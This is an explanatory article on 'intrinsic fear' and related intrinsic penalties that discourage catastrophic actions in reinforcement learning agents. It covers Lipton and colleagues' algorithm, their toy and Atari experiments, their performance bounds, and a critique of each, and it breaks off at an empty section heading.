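# Intrinsic fear and other intrinsic penalties for discouraging unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning

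## What is an intrinsic penalty?

An intrinsic penalty is a negative number that a reinforcement learning agent computes itself and adds to its reward, so that training steers it away from dangerous situations before any harm occurs. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The best-known intrinsic penalty is "intrinsic fear", which Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues described in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018). A second learned model estimates how close the agent is to disaster, and the algorithm subtracts that estimate from the value the agent is learning. "Fear" refers to the signal's function and does not imply that the machine feels anything.

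### The reinforcement learning loop

A robot carries parcels along the upper floor of a building, where one corridor runs past the top of a staircase. At each step the robot is in a state s, which covers its position, its speed and what its camera shows. It takes an action a, such as moving forward, turning or stopping. The environment then produces a new state and a reward r, a single number that might be 1 when the robot delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time.

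Most rewards come some way down the line, so the agent needs a way of weighing later ones against earlier ones. The usual device is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked case with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Suppose these are the robot's two routes, 15 steps past the stairs or 17 steps round by another corridor. The short route wins, and it goes on winning when it is dangerous. If a fall simply ends the trip with no reward, and the next trip starts afresh, the short route keeps the higher expected return until the chance of falling reaches about 2%. That is one fall in fifty trips. The arithmetic is sound; the trouble is that the reward counts only parcels, so a robot in pieces at the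 foot of the stairs costs one missed delivery.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of ending a "non-descriptive terminal condition". The episode stops, but the agent receives no negative reward for it.

To choose well at the point where the corridors part, the robot needs an estimate of what each action is worth in the long run. The action-value function Q(s, a) is that estimate: the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent with an accurate Q can simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning builds the function from single steps of experience. After each step the algorithm computes a target,

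y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and it moves Q(s, a) a little towards y. Because the target contains the value of the next state, information travels backwards. A large negative reward at the bottom of the stairs first lowers the value of stepping off the edge. If the robot has other options at the edge, the damage stops there; where a fall has become hard to avoid, the value of the steps leading up to it sinks as well.

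In Q-learning, the policy is implicit in the learned values. Other algorithms, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups under policy optimisation, adjust the parameters of an explicit policy. A penalty can be used with either kind of algorithm, since both learn from reward.

For a robot on a small grid, a table can hold one Q-value for every pair of state and action, but a camera produces too many possible images for a table. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) shrank a simulated car's camera frames to 84 by 84 grey pixels before giving them to a network. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible frames is still about 17,000 digits long. Practitioners therefore approximate Q with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, which takes in an image and outputs a value for each action. A training update on one image also changes the values for similar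 images, so the robot does not have to approach the stairs from every possible angle.

The same spreading of updates can also undo what a network has learned about the stairs. A table keeps its entry for the stairs however long the robot stays away from them, but Lipton and colleagues point out that a network's estimates can drift back up. Once the agent has learned to avoid falling, falls become a vanishingly small share of the experience it trains on. According to Lipton and colleagues, even a huge negative reward for each fall does not solve this for the typical deep Q-network (DQN, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning), because its effect fades when the trips with falls drop out of the stored experience. Another drawback is that the robot must fall to receive the negative reward.

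### Catastrophes and danger states

A catastrophe, in this literature, is a state or event that the designer says the agent should never, or almost never, reach. For the robot it is a fall down the stairs. A danger state is a state from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away, and Lipton and colleagues give this an exact form. Let d(s, c) be the smallest number of steps that leads from state s to catastrophe c. Then s is a danger state if d(s, c) < k for at least one catastrophe c, where the designer picks k. With k = 5, the danger zone on the landing contains every position from which four moves or fewer can end in a fall. (Where chance affects the outcome of actions, they replace the smallest number of steps with the minimum average time to get there.)

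The definition of a danger state relies on the physical world changing gradually. Lipton and colleagues observe, for example, that a parked car is not under water one second later. If any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state.

The penalty also relies on the assumption that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. This holds for a delivery robot if the staircase is at the dead end of a corridor. If the lift doors open right beside the top step, the robot's ordinary work takes it through danger states every day, and a blanket aversion to them would stop the deliveries. Sanchez and colleagues raise the same difficulty about traffic. A self-driving car has to drive among other vehicles even though they are a potential danger, so an agent that learns to minimise their presence has learned the wrong thing.

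In practice, the agent doesn't have access to d(s, c), so it has to use a danger predictor instead, which is any learned model that estimates how likely a state or action is to lead to a catastrophe. The predictor usually outputs a graded score, so being near the edge and moving fast can score higher than being near the edge and stationary.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when a person does something to get a particular outcome, such as a prize, and intrinsically motivated when the person does it for its own sake. In 2004 Singh, Barto and Chentanez built this distinction into a learning algorithm in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning places the source of reward, the "critic", in the environment, but an animal's reward signals come from processes in its own brain. The paper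 therefore divides the environment into an external part and an internal part, puts the critic in the internal part, and draws the "organism" as containing both the agent and the critic.

Their test environment was a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey that makes frightened sounds if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. The agent treated changes in light and sound as noteworthy events. For each such event it received an intrinsic reward of τ(1 − P), where P is how strongly its current model had predicted the event and τ is a constant. The first time the light comes on, P is close to 0 and the reward is large. With practice P rises, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on to something harder. The algorithm added this number to the ordinary reward inside the Q-learning target:

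y = r(extrinsic) + r(intrinsic) + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Rewarding an agent for surprise was an old idea by then. Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a scheme in 1991 for curiosity and boredom in neural controllers, and Singh, Barto and Chentanez list his work on curiosity among the work most closely related to their own.

Fear uses the same slot in the equation with the opposite sign. Lipton and colleagues describe their method in just these terms: curiosity pays a bonus for novel transitions, and intrinsic fear charges a penalty for catastrophic ones. In general form the agent learns from

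r(total) = r(extrinsic) − λ · D(s′),

where D is the output of the danger predictor for the new state and λ sets how much it counts. On the robot's short route, a single subtraction of 0.03 halfway along is enough to bring the return down from 0.86 to about 0.83. The long route, at 0.84, now wins, and no robot has fallen to bring this about. Negative signals of this kind remain a small part of the field. Sanchez and colleagues name two intrinsic-reward topics that researchers have studied in depth, exploration and the learning of skills, and cite only a few efforts on the negative side.

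Fear fits poorly with the intrinsic motivation tradition it comes from in one respect, which is that it has to last. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, warn that an intrinsic reward effectively redefines the agent's problem, so the agent may pursue the reward at the expense of the task. One of their remedies is to make intrinsic rewards transient, so that the agent eventually returns to the original problem. Curiosity fades by itself as surprise wears off. If fear faded, the robot would return to the short route, so a designer who uses fear has to accept a permanently altered objective and hope that the change is harmless.

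Researchers disagree about what makes a reward intrinsic. Barto and Şimşek note that all reward is intrinsic if the critic sits inside the organism, so they instead call a reward extrinsic if it is specific to one problem and intrinsic if it serves a wide class of problems. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) also requires independence from the domain, along with derivation from the agent's own history and model. By that test, a danger predictor that has learned about one staircase is hardly intrinsic. Lipton et al. and Sanchez et al. use a looser test, under which a reward is intrinsic if the agent's internal machinery produces it. Singh, Lewis et al. (2010), in a later paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, described the computational difference between the two kinds of motivation as "murky" and controversial, which seems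 fair. The looser test fits fear, and the mathematics is the same under either test. It is better to measure whether a penalty serves many problems or only one than to make this part of the definition.

### Four uses of a danger signal

Suppose the robot now has a danger predictor that works reasonably well. The designer can use its output in at least four ways, only one of which is an intrinsic penalty in the strict sense.

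The designer can subtract the output from the reward, as above, so that the agent trades off danger against parcels delivered. This method is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm, but someone has to choose the weight λ. If λ is too small, the robot still takes the short route, and if it is too large, the robot may never leave its charging station.

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit on unsafe events. The algorithm counts these events separately from the reward, as a safety cost, and maximises reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit, for example no more than one fall in ten thousand trips. Most people find such a limit easier to state and defend than a value of λ. The two approaches are more alike than they sound, because a common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, with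 the algorithm raising the penalty for as long as the agent exceeds the limit.

A blocker vetoes unsafe actions without changing the reward. If the robot's policy selects "forward" and the blocker judges that this leads over the edge, the robot stops or does something else. Lipton and colleagues cite a related early method from 2008, in which Hans and colleagues paired a safety function that identifies unsafe states with a backup policy that steers away from them, though only for problems small enough to represent in a table. Blocking can prevent the first fall, which a penalty learned from the agent's own falls cannot do. But it requires more knowledge. Sanchez and colleagues object that control-based methods of stopping dangerous actions require an understanding of how the environment responds to each action. If training never penalizes the robot for trying to go over the edge, the policy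 may also keep choosing "forward" there indefinitely, in which case the robot's safety depends entirely on the blocker.

Finally, the robot can halt and call for help when the danger estimate passes a threshold. A person then decides the hard cases, and may know things that the predictor does not. This works for a robot that can safely stand still at the top of the stairs for ten minutes, but it helps much less for a car at speed. A low threshold also produces so many calls that the person answering them soon loses patience.

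The cap, the veto and the call for help are the main alternatives to the intrinsic penalty, and a designer can combine them with it. A veto or a call for help protects the robot only while that mechanism is running. An intrinsic penalty changes the robot's learned values during training, so in the plain version of the method the danger predictor can be removed after training and the robot will still turn away from the stairs, provided it has learned to avoid them.

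### Where the signal comes from

All of this requires a danger signal, which can come from several sources. The most direct is past catastrophes. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues, for example, learns from the states that came shortly before each catastrophe. People can also supply the signal through labels, demonstrations or physiological responses, as when McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict human drivers' pulse from what the drivers saw. A world model, which predicts the results of an action, allows an agent to penalise a predicted fall before it happens. Uncertainty, typically measured by disagreement among several trained models, can also serve as a warning. Barto and Şimşek report a similar idea from psychology, Berlyne's hypothesis that novelty attracts in moderate amounts and repels in large ones. Finally, the signal can come from the agent's effect on the world.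 A penalty on this effect needs no list of disasters, because it penalises the agent for changing more than the task requires.

Each of these signals can be judged by whether it changes what the agent does in training, how much it hinders the task, and whether the learned aversion holds elsewhere. On the last point, *Reinforcement Learning* separates generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments. A robot generalises across states if it avoids its own staircase when it approaches from an unfamiliar side, and across environments if it avoids an escalator in a building it has never entered. Safe behaviour near the staircase is weak evidence that it will avoid the escalator.

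## How does the intrinsic fear algorithm work, and what did it achieve?

Intrinsic fear was first proposed to fix a specific fault in deep Q-networks. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued that such a network can learn to avoid a disaster, stop encountering it, forget it and then cause it again, repeating this cycle for as long as it trains. Their example is a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill forever.

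The 2016 version tested the idea on two toy problems and one Atari game. Later versions added two more Atari games, and the 2018 version also contains two theorems about how much the penalty can reduce the agent's performance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed the work under safe exploration as a contribution to a workshop on reliable machine learning.

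### Why a large negative reward is not enough

The effect of a large negative reward, say −1,000 for each fall, fades because of how a DQN uses its stored experience. The DQN stores each step in a replay buffer as a transition (s, a, r, s′). After every move, it draws a small random batch from the buffer and adjusts its weights to bring its predictions closer to the targets for that batch. The −1,000 therefore affects the weights only when a batch contains a fall.

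Suppose an agent falls 500 times in its first 100,000 steps and then learns to stay clear of the edge. If the buffer keeps the latest million transitions, the last fall drops out after another million steps, and from then on the size of the penalty makes no difference. If the buffer keeps every transition, falls still become rarer in the training batches, only more slowly. After ten million steps they make up one transition in 20,000, so a batch of 32 contains a fall about once in 625 updates. Lipton and colleagues say this dilution happens whether the network trains on the newest experience, a recent window or everything so far.

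While falls are missing from the batches, updates on ordinary states can let the values near the edge drift back up. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. (The "catastrophe" in that phrase is the loss of what the network had learned, and has nothing to do with falls.)

Older methods offered other ways to make an agent careful, and Lipton and colleagues explain why they didn't adopt them. One is a rule that Matthias Heger proposed in 1994, which replaces the usual update with

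Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) ).

Because of the minimum, a bad outcome lowers the value permanently. This prevents forgetting, at least when values are stored in a table, but it also makes the agent plan for the worst outcome it has ever had from each action, even if that outcome was just bad luck. Another family of methods penalises variable returns. Lipton and colleagues object that these methods change the objective everywhere, when the designer may want the agent to avoid only a small set of states and otherwise maximise its return. A third approach restricts the agent to policies that the designer already knows to be safe, but designers of complex systems rarely have that knowledge.

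To use intrinsic fear, the designer needs a catastrophe detector, a device such as a car's impact sensor that recognises a disaster once it has happened. The designer doesn't have to specify in advance which situations lead to an impact.

### Adventure Seeker

To show the fault in its barest form, Lipton and colleagues invented a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is one number s between 0 and 1, the player's position, and the only actions are left (a = −1) and right (a = +1). Each action moves the player by 0.01, plus noise:

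s′ = s + 0.01 · a + η,

where η is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The noise is thus about as large as the step. The reward at each turn equals s, so a player higher up the hill earns more. A player who passes 1 falls off, which ends the episode and all further reward, and the same happens below 0. Episodes start at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75.

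The solution is to pick a turning point near the top, then move right when below it and left when above it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a player who starts at 0.5, climbs to 0.9 and hovers there collects a return of about 83. A player who keeps moving right falls off after about 50 moves and collects about 29. A turning point of 0.9 leaves a margin of ten steps, which the noise will almost never carry the player across.

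A DQN quickly found a nearly optimal turning point, but with further training it alternated between turning there and moving right from every position. Over time the swings evened out, leaving a constant number of deaths per turn that more training did not reduce. Lipton and colleagues saw this in all their runs.

The policy would collapse in this direction because a player who turns back at 0.9 gathers almost all its experience near 0.9. In that experience, higher positions always earn more and the player never falls. The network estimates the values of "left" and "right" as functions of position, and once the falls have gone from its training batches, it has no data to keep the estimate for "right" low near the edge. When that estimate exceeds the estimate for "left" everywhere, the player walks off the hill. The falls then re-enter the buffer and the network learns the turning point again.

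The game is artificial, but rewards that rise all the way to the point of disaster are common enough. Lipton and colleagues describe a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave, and so learns to press harder at a steeper angle, with the cut lying just past the best possible shave. A vehicle that earns more for going faster is in the same position. (The barber is also an awkward case for their own method, which assumes that the best policy keeps well away from the catastrophe.)

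### The algorithm step by step

An agent with intrinsic fear has two networks, an ordinary DQN and a fear model. The fear model takes in a state and outputs the estimated probability of a catastrophe within the next few moves. In the experiments it had the same architecture as the DQN except for the output layer, but any classifier would work. The designer sets a fear radius k, a fear factor λ and a phase-in length. Training then repeats the following steps.

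1. The agent acts, usually by taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally by taking a random one, and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. If the catastrophe detector fires, the algorithm looks back over the episode. It copies the last k states before the catastrophe into a danger list and all the earlier ones into a safe list. If the episode was shorter than k moves, every state in it goes into the danger list.
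3. The algorithm updates the DQN on a random batch from the replay buffer, with the fear model's output subtracted from the learning target.
4. The algorithm updates the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger list, with label 1, and half from the safe list, with label 0.

The half-and-half sampling keeps the fear model from forgetting disasters, as the DQN can. Disasters vanish from the DQN's training data as the policy improves, but half of every batch used to train the fear model still consists of states that came just before a disaster, even if the last one was ten million steps ago. Lipton and colleagues compare this with the way people remember traumatic events vividly while other memories of the same period fade.

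The DQN can still drift, but the consequence is now milder. When the player on the hill starts to edge towards 1 again, the penalty appears in the learning targets as soon as the player enters the danger zone, some steps before the fall, and this makes the agent turn back. The designer can therefore remove the fear model only once the agent has stopped learning.

Sampling half from each list inflates the fear model's output when danger is rare. Suppose episodes last 50 moves and k is 5, so that a tenth of all recorded states carry the danger label. Take a position from which a fall has followed within five moves one time in ten. In the balanced batches, dangerous and safe examples of that position are equally common, so a well-trained fear model outputs 0.5 rather than 0.1. If the true frequency is one in a hundred, the output is about 0.08. Lipton and colleagues call the output a probability,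 but it is better to read it as a ranking of states by danger. A designer who set λ by deciding the total penalty for one death would end up with a penalty several times too large.

Lipton and colleagues collect the danger labels throughout training, so the fear model learns which states were dangerous under any policy the agent has had. A tilt that was fatal early in training stays on the danger list even after the agent has learned to recover from it.

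### The learning target

With fear, the Q-learning target becomes

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · d(s′),

where d(s′) is the fear model's output for the new state. As an example, put the player of Adventure Seeker at 0.96, with λ = 40 (the value Lipton and colleagues used) and γ = 0.99. Suppose the network has begun to drift and values the next state at 94 if the player goes right to 0.97, and at 93 if the player goes left to 0.95. Suppose also that the fear model outputs 0.8 for 0.97 and 0.4 for 0.95. The reward for this turn is 0.96 either way.

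| | Right, to 0.97 | Left, to 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target without fear | 0.96 + 0.99 × 94 = 94.02 | 0.96 + 0.99 × 93 = 93.03 |
| Fear penalty | 40 × 0.8 = 32 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 |
| Target with fear | 62.02 | 77.03 |

Without fear, an error of one point in the network's estimates is enough to send the player right. Adding fear sends the player left, and the error would have to exceed 15 points to change that. A turn on the hill earns at most 1, so the penalty for a single step into a state that scores 0.8 cancels the reward from 32 turns at the top.

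The formula that Lipton and colleagues print for the fear target omits the discount factor γ, which appears in their formula for ordinary Q-learning. The omission makes little difference to a single update, where it would raise the target for going right from 62.02 to 62.96. Over a long run it matters a great deal, because a player who never falls collects a positive reward at every turn. Without discounting, the sum of those rewards has no limit, so the network would have no finite value to settle on. The omission is almost certainly a slip, but anyone reproducing the results has to decide whether the original code included γ.

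The phase-in raises a similar question. At the start of training the fear model has random weights and its output is noise, so the algorithm raises the fear factor gradually:

λ(t) = min( λ, λ · t / K ),

where t counts moves and K is the phase-in length. With λ = 40 and K = 1,000, the factor is 10 after 250 moves and reaches 40 after 1,000. In the printed pseudocode, however, λ(t) appears only in the line for transitions that end the episode, where the target is the reward minus λ(t). The line for all other transitions uses the full λ from the first move, which would expose the DQN to the untrained fear model at full strength.

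Because of the line for final transitions, the agent with fear also receives a direct penalty for dying, of up to 40 points on the hill, while the plain DQN in the comparison gets 0. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the direct penalty and some from the fear model. Training a DQN with the same −40 for each fall and no fear model would separate the two effects. Lipton and colleagues make a good argument, described above, that the effect of a direct penalty wouldn't last, but the comparison of their two agents doesn't test it.

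### Results on the toy problems

For Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear radius to 5, since a player on the hill needs only a few moves' warning to get away from the edge. The fear factor reached its full value of 40 after 1,000 moves. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 128 units. All the agents with fear stopped dying after at most 14 episodes. Their last episode never ended, so their reward grew too large to plot. The plain DQN kept dying at a constant rate.

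This result is clear, though the problem was built to produce it. Even here, the assumption that the best policy avoids the danger zone is slightly wrong. On a rough estimate with γ = 0.99, the best point to turn back is around 0.96, about four steps from the edge, which is inside a danger zone with a radius of five steps. An agent that fears that zone turns back earlier than it needs to. It loses only a few per cent of the reward, because an agent at 0.92 earns nearly as much as one at 0.96. The loss would be larger on a hill where the reward rose steeply just before the edge.

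The second toy problem was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole is up and the cart is on the screen. There are four kinds of catastrophe, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the plain DQN again settled into a constant rate of failures, typically with 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes per run.

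The fear radius mattered here. Lipton and colleagues first tried a shorter one, apparently 5 as on the hill, with mixed results. Some runs went well, with only a few hundred catastrophes over millions of steps, but others failed. The fear model's outputs suggested a reason. In the failed runs, the output rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, the output often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the DQN a gradual penalty to learn from instead of a sudden one. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20, and the agents with fear then far outperformed the plain DQN.

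The two problems probably differ because of how their states are labelled. On the hill, noise is as large as the step, so the same position is sometimes five moves from a fall and sometimes fifteen. It is therefore sometimes labelled dangerous and sometimes safe, and the fear model learns an intermediate score. A pole that has begun to topple follows much the same path each time. With a short radius, a given angle and speed then nearly always gets the same label, and the model can learn a score that jumps too late to help. A wide radius can label too many states as dangerous. A player who starts at 0.75 on the hill and walks straight off makes about 25 moves, so a radius of 25 would mark the whole walk as dangerous, including the starting position.

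Intrinsic fear reduced the number of dropped poles from several thousand to a few hundred, but did not eliminate them. The fear model learns from catastrophes, so it cannot recognise danger until the first one has happened, and it needs repeated examples. Sanchez and colleagues criticise approaches that have to visit dangerous states to learn about them, because on a real robot those visits may destroy the machine. The harm is negligible in simulation, where Lipton and colleagues ran all their experiments.

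### Results on Atari games

The Atari experiments used Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, each with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Lipton and colleagues treated every lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the plain DQN in all three games, but what this implies about safety differs a good deal between games.

Intrinsic fear had mixed results in Seaquest, where the agent steers a swimmer who shoots fish for points, must surface for oxygen, and dies by touching a fish or running out of air. With intrinsic fear, the agent scored significantly higher but died about as often. It seemed to die less often early in training, then moved to a style of play with more deaths and more points. Lipton and colleagues say this interplay between the signals needs more study. The agent got more points per death, but the method failed to reduce deaths,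 which is its purpose.

The fear factor may have been too small. At 0.5, the agent loses half a point for entering a state that the fear model scores at 1, so it may still gain overall if it can shoot a fish there. If so, the penalty helped the agent learn the game by indicating which states were dangerous, and the agent then used what it had learned to score points. Seaquest may also break the assumption about danger zones, because fish are both the source of points and the cause of death, and an agent that is never within five moves of a fish can't score much. A larger fear factor would help in the first case but ruin the agent's score in the second. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

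In Asteroids, the agent pilots a ship, earns points by shooting asteroids, and loses a life in a collision. The improvement was larger than in Seaquest.

The contrast was most striking in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and earns points only when the chicken reaches the other side. If a car hits the chicken, it goes back to the start. Over a few thousand episodes, the plain DQN explored at random and never completed a crossing, so it received no reward, while the agent with fear improved rapidly.

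Forgetting can't explain this, because the plain DQN had learned nothing to forget. In Freeway, a chicken that moves at random is hit constantly, and the fear model could learn from each collision, while the game's own score stayed at zero and gave the plain DQN no information. A fairer comparison would be with a DQN that loses a point for every collision, because both agents would then have information about the cars and only the method would differ. The result supports Lipton and colleagues' second purpose for fear, which was to speed up learning by showing the agent early on where not to go, but it is weak evidence for the first, which was to protect against repeated disasters.

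The baselines also warrant some caution. OpenAI (2017) said it released its own implementations of DQN and three variants because reinforcement learning results are very noisy, small bugs are easy to miss, and many papers leave out tricks their methods depend on. It wanted to keep researchers from mistaking comparisons with buggy or untuned versions of older algorithms for apparent advances. Nothing in Lipton and colleagues' paper suggests that their DQN was buggy or untuned. But OpenAI's warning applies to comparisons like their Atari one, which ran for a few thousand episodes against a DQN that in one game had not yet begun to learn. The collapse on the hill is harder to attribute to tuning alone, since it recurred in run after run and the problem has only one variable.

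### Is forgetting really the cause?

Lipton and colleagues tried keeping disasters in memory and replaying them more often, which is simpler than adding a second network. They report that this did not improve on the plain DQN, which suggests that missing data was not the only reason for the constant death rate.

They mention this in a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence, but it is surprising if forgetting is the explanation. The way Q-learning uses a replayed fall partly explains it. Replaying the transition over the edge directly updates only the value of the last step. It can change the values of earlier steps only through the maximum over the next actions, and that maximum stays high as long as turning back from the edge looks good. The fear model learns about all k states directly, from labels that never change, so it gives the agent information that replaying the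 same deaths does not.

The other possibility is that DQN is unstable for reasons that have little to do with missing data. Some colleagues of Lipton and his co-authors wondered if the trouble came from off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action, even if the agent sometimes takes a random one. The failures persisted when the team repeated the toy experiments with expected SARSA, a variant whose target uses the average value of the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one.

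That test does not rule out a related cause, overestimated action values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that DQN substantially overestimates action values in some Atari games. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high, and the target then passes the error on to earlier states. Near the edge of the hill, one inflated value for "right" is enough to send the player over. Expected SARSA would remove little of this error, because its average over actions is very close to the maximum when the agent nearly always takes its top-rated action. A better test would be to run Adventure Seeker with van Hasselt and colleagues' correction for DQN and see if the deaths continue.

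Later work suggests that the instability is more general. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that in a typical set-up, such as DQN on Atari, the action with the highest estimated value changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. At that pace, an agent near an edge could switch from "left" to "right" long before the falls had left its buffer. In *Does DQN Learn?*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) showed numerically that DQN often ends up with a worse policy than it started with, even under conditions where it sees every state and action infinitely often. Tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to find the optimal values under those conditions. Keeping the falls in the buffer would therefore not be enough to guarantee that DQN learns to avoid them.

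None of this refutes the broader claim by Lipton and colleagues that the trouble comes from approximating values with a network at all. Several causes may well act together on the hill. Churn or overestimation could push the player towards the edge, and the absence of falls could leave the error uncorrected. But these explanations do change what to expect from intrinsic fear. The penalty adds a large, steady term to the targets near the edge, so errors of ordinary size, whatever their cause, no longer determine what the agent does there. It doesn't repair the DQN's memory or make its estimates accurate.

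This interpretation also limits the findings to agents that act on learned values, as a DQN does. Many policy-optimisation methods discard their experience after a few updates, so they lose their record of an accident even sooner, but they don't take a maximum over action values, which can inflate a DQN's estimates. Experiments with a DQN in Adventure Seeker can't show whether these methods lose an aversion at the same rate.

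If the penalty works by outweighing errors, its size is critical. Lipton and colleagues set this size, called the fear factor, by hand. They used 40 on the hill, where the agent earns at most 1 per turn, and 0.5 in the Atari games. The deaths stopped on the hill but continued in Seaquest, one of the Atari games.

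## How large must the penalty be, and what does it guarantee?

Lipton and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the fear factor, but they proved limits on how much reward the agent can lose because of it. Other researchers later obtained results on how large a penalty is enough to prevent a disaster, using different assumptions.

### How much reward fear can cost

The theorem on lost reward uses the average reward per step,

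η(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the factor 1 − γ rescales the discounted return so that an agent earning 1 at every step scores exactly 1. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the extrinsic reward alone, and let π_F be optimal once the fear penalty is included. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that π* spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. Then

η(π*) ≥ η(π_F) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

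To prove the bound, suppose the agent follows π* in the environment with fear. An accurate fear model outputs 0 outside the danger zone and at most 1 inside it, so the penalty lowers the average reward of π* by at most λε per step. Since π_F is optimal in that environment, its penalised score is at least as high as that of π*. Penalties can only lower a score, so the extrinsic reward of π_F is at least its penalised score.

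With λ = 40, the value from Adventure Seeker, the bound λε is uninformative unless the best policy spends less than one step in forty near danger. Average reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and λε reaches 1 at ε = 0.025. In that environment the best policy hovers inside the danger zone, so the bound is many times larger than 1, although the actual loss is probably small. The bound is tighter with a fear factor of 0.5, as in the Atari games. If the best policy spent a tenth of its time in danger, the loss would be at most 0.05 per step.

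The same proof works if we replace λε with λ times the fear model's average output along the path of π*. This form is more practical because a real fear model also gives scores of 0.1 or 0.3 to states outside the danger zone. If a delivery robot's fear model scored ordinary corridors at 0.1 all day, the permitted loss at λ = 40 would be 4, so the bound would again guarantee nothing.

The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses, but not how many catastrophes it causes. It compares the agent with the best policy for the extrinsic reward, and that policy may risk catastrophe, as the parcel robot's short route past the stairs does. A robot trained with fear that kept taking this route, and sometimes fell, would still satisfy the theorem.

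The same argument also limits time spent near danger, though Lipton and colleagues don't derive this limit. Suppose some policy never enters the danger zone. The penalty on π_F can't exceed the extra reward it earns over that safe policy, which is at most 1 per step. With an accurate fear model that outputs 1 throughout the zone, π_F therefore spends at most 1/λ of its time there, or 2.5% for λ = 40. This still doesn't limit deaths. An agent that spends 95 steps in safety and five in the danger zone, and then dies, has a discounted danger share of only 1.9% at γ = 0.99, so it could die this way in every episode and stay under 2.5%.

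### What errors in the fear model do

A learned fear model makes mistakes, and Lipton and colleagues have a separate theorem for them. It limits how much average reward, with the fear penalty counted in, an agent loses by training with the learned model instead of an accurate one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is of the order of

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan).

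Here N is the number of labelled states and γ_plan is the discount factor used in training, which may be lower than the true γ. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. When γ_plan equals γ, the expression simplifies to λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N. More data reduces the loss, while a larger fear factor proportionally increases the loss from each error.

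"Of the order of" leaves out a constant, which is 3,200 in the proof. With a VC dimension of 1,000 (small for a network that processes images), λ = 40 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require more than a billion labelled states. The theorem is therefore informative about the trend but very little help with any particular training run.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that a smaller γ_plan can reduce the harm from an imperfect fear model. Taken literally, however, the formula shows no such benefit when the bound is informative. If λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N is below 1, the bound is lowest when γ_plan equals γ, as they acknowledge in their appendix. If it is above 1, the bound exceeds 1 for every γ_plan and is therefore uninformative.

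The theorem also depends on a condition that is hard to meet. Learning theory gives a rate of 1/N when some classifier in the family labels every state correctly. On the hill, noise makes the labels inconsistent, so no such classifier exists and the usual rate is the slower 1/√N.

The proof also needs training examples drawn from the states that the final policy visits, whereas the fear model learns from states that earlier policies visited. For this the appendix adds a further term,

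λ/(1 − γ_plan) · ∫ |ω_new(s) − ω_old(s)| ds,

where ω(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s. The definition of the loss contains a factor of 1 − γ that should cancel the fraction in front, but the term is large even then. With λ = 40 it reaches 1 as soon as an update moves 1.25% of the agent's time to different states. Lipton and colleagues expect the term to shrink as successive updates become smaller. The policy churn that Schaul and colleagues found in DQNs suggests that it may shrink slowly.

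### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

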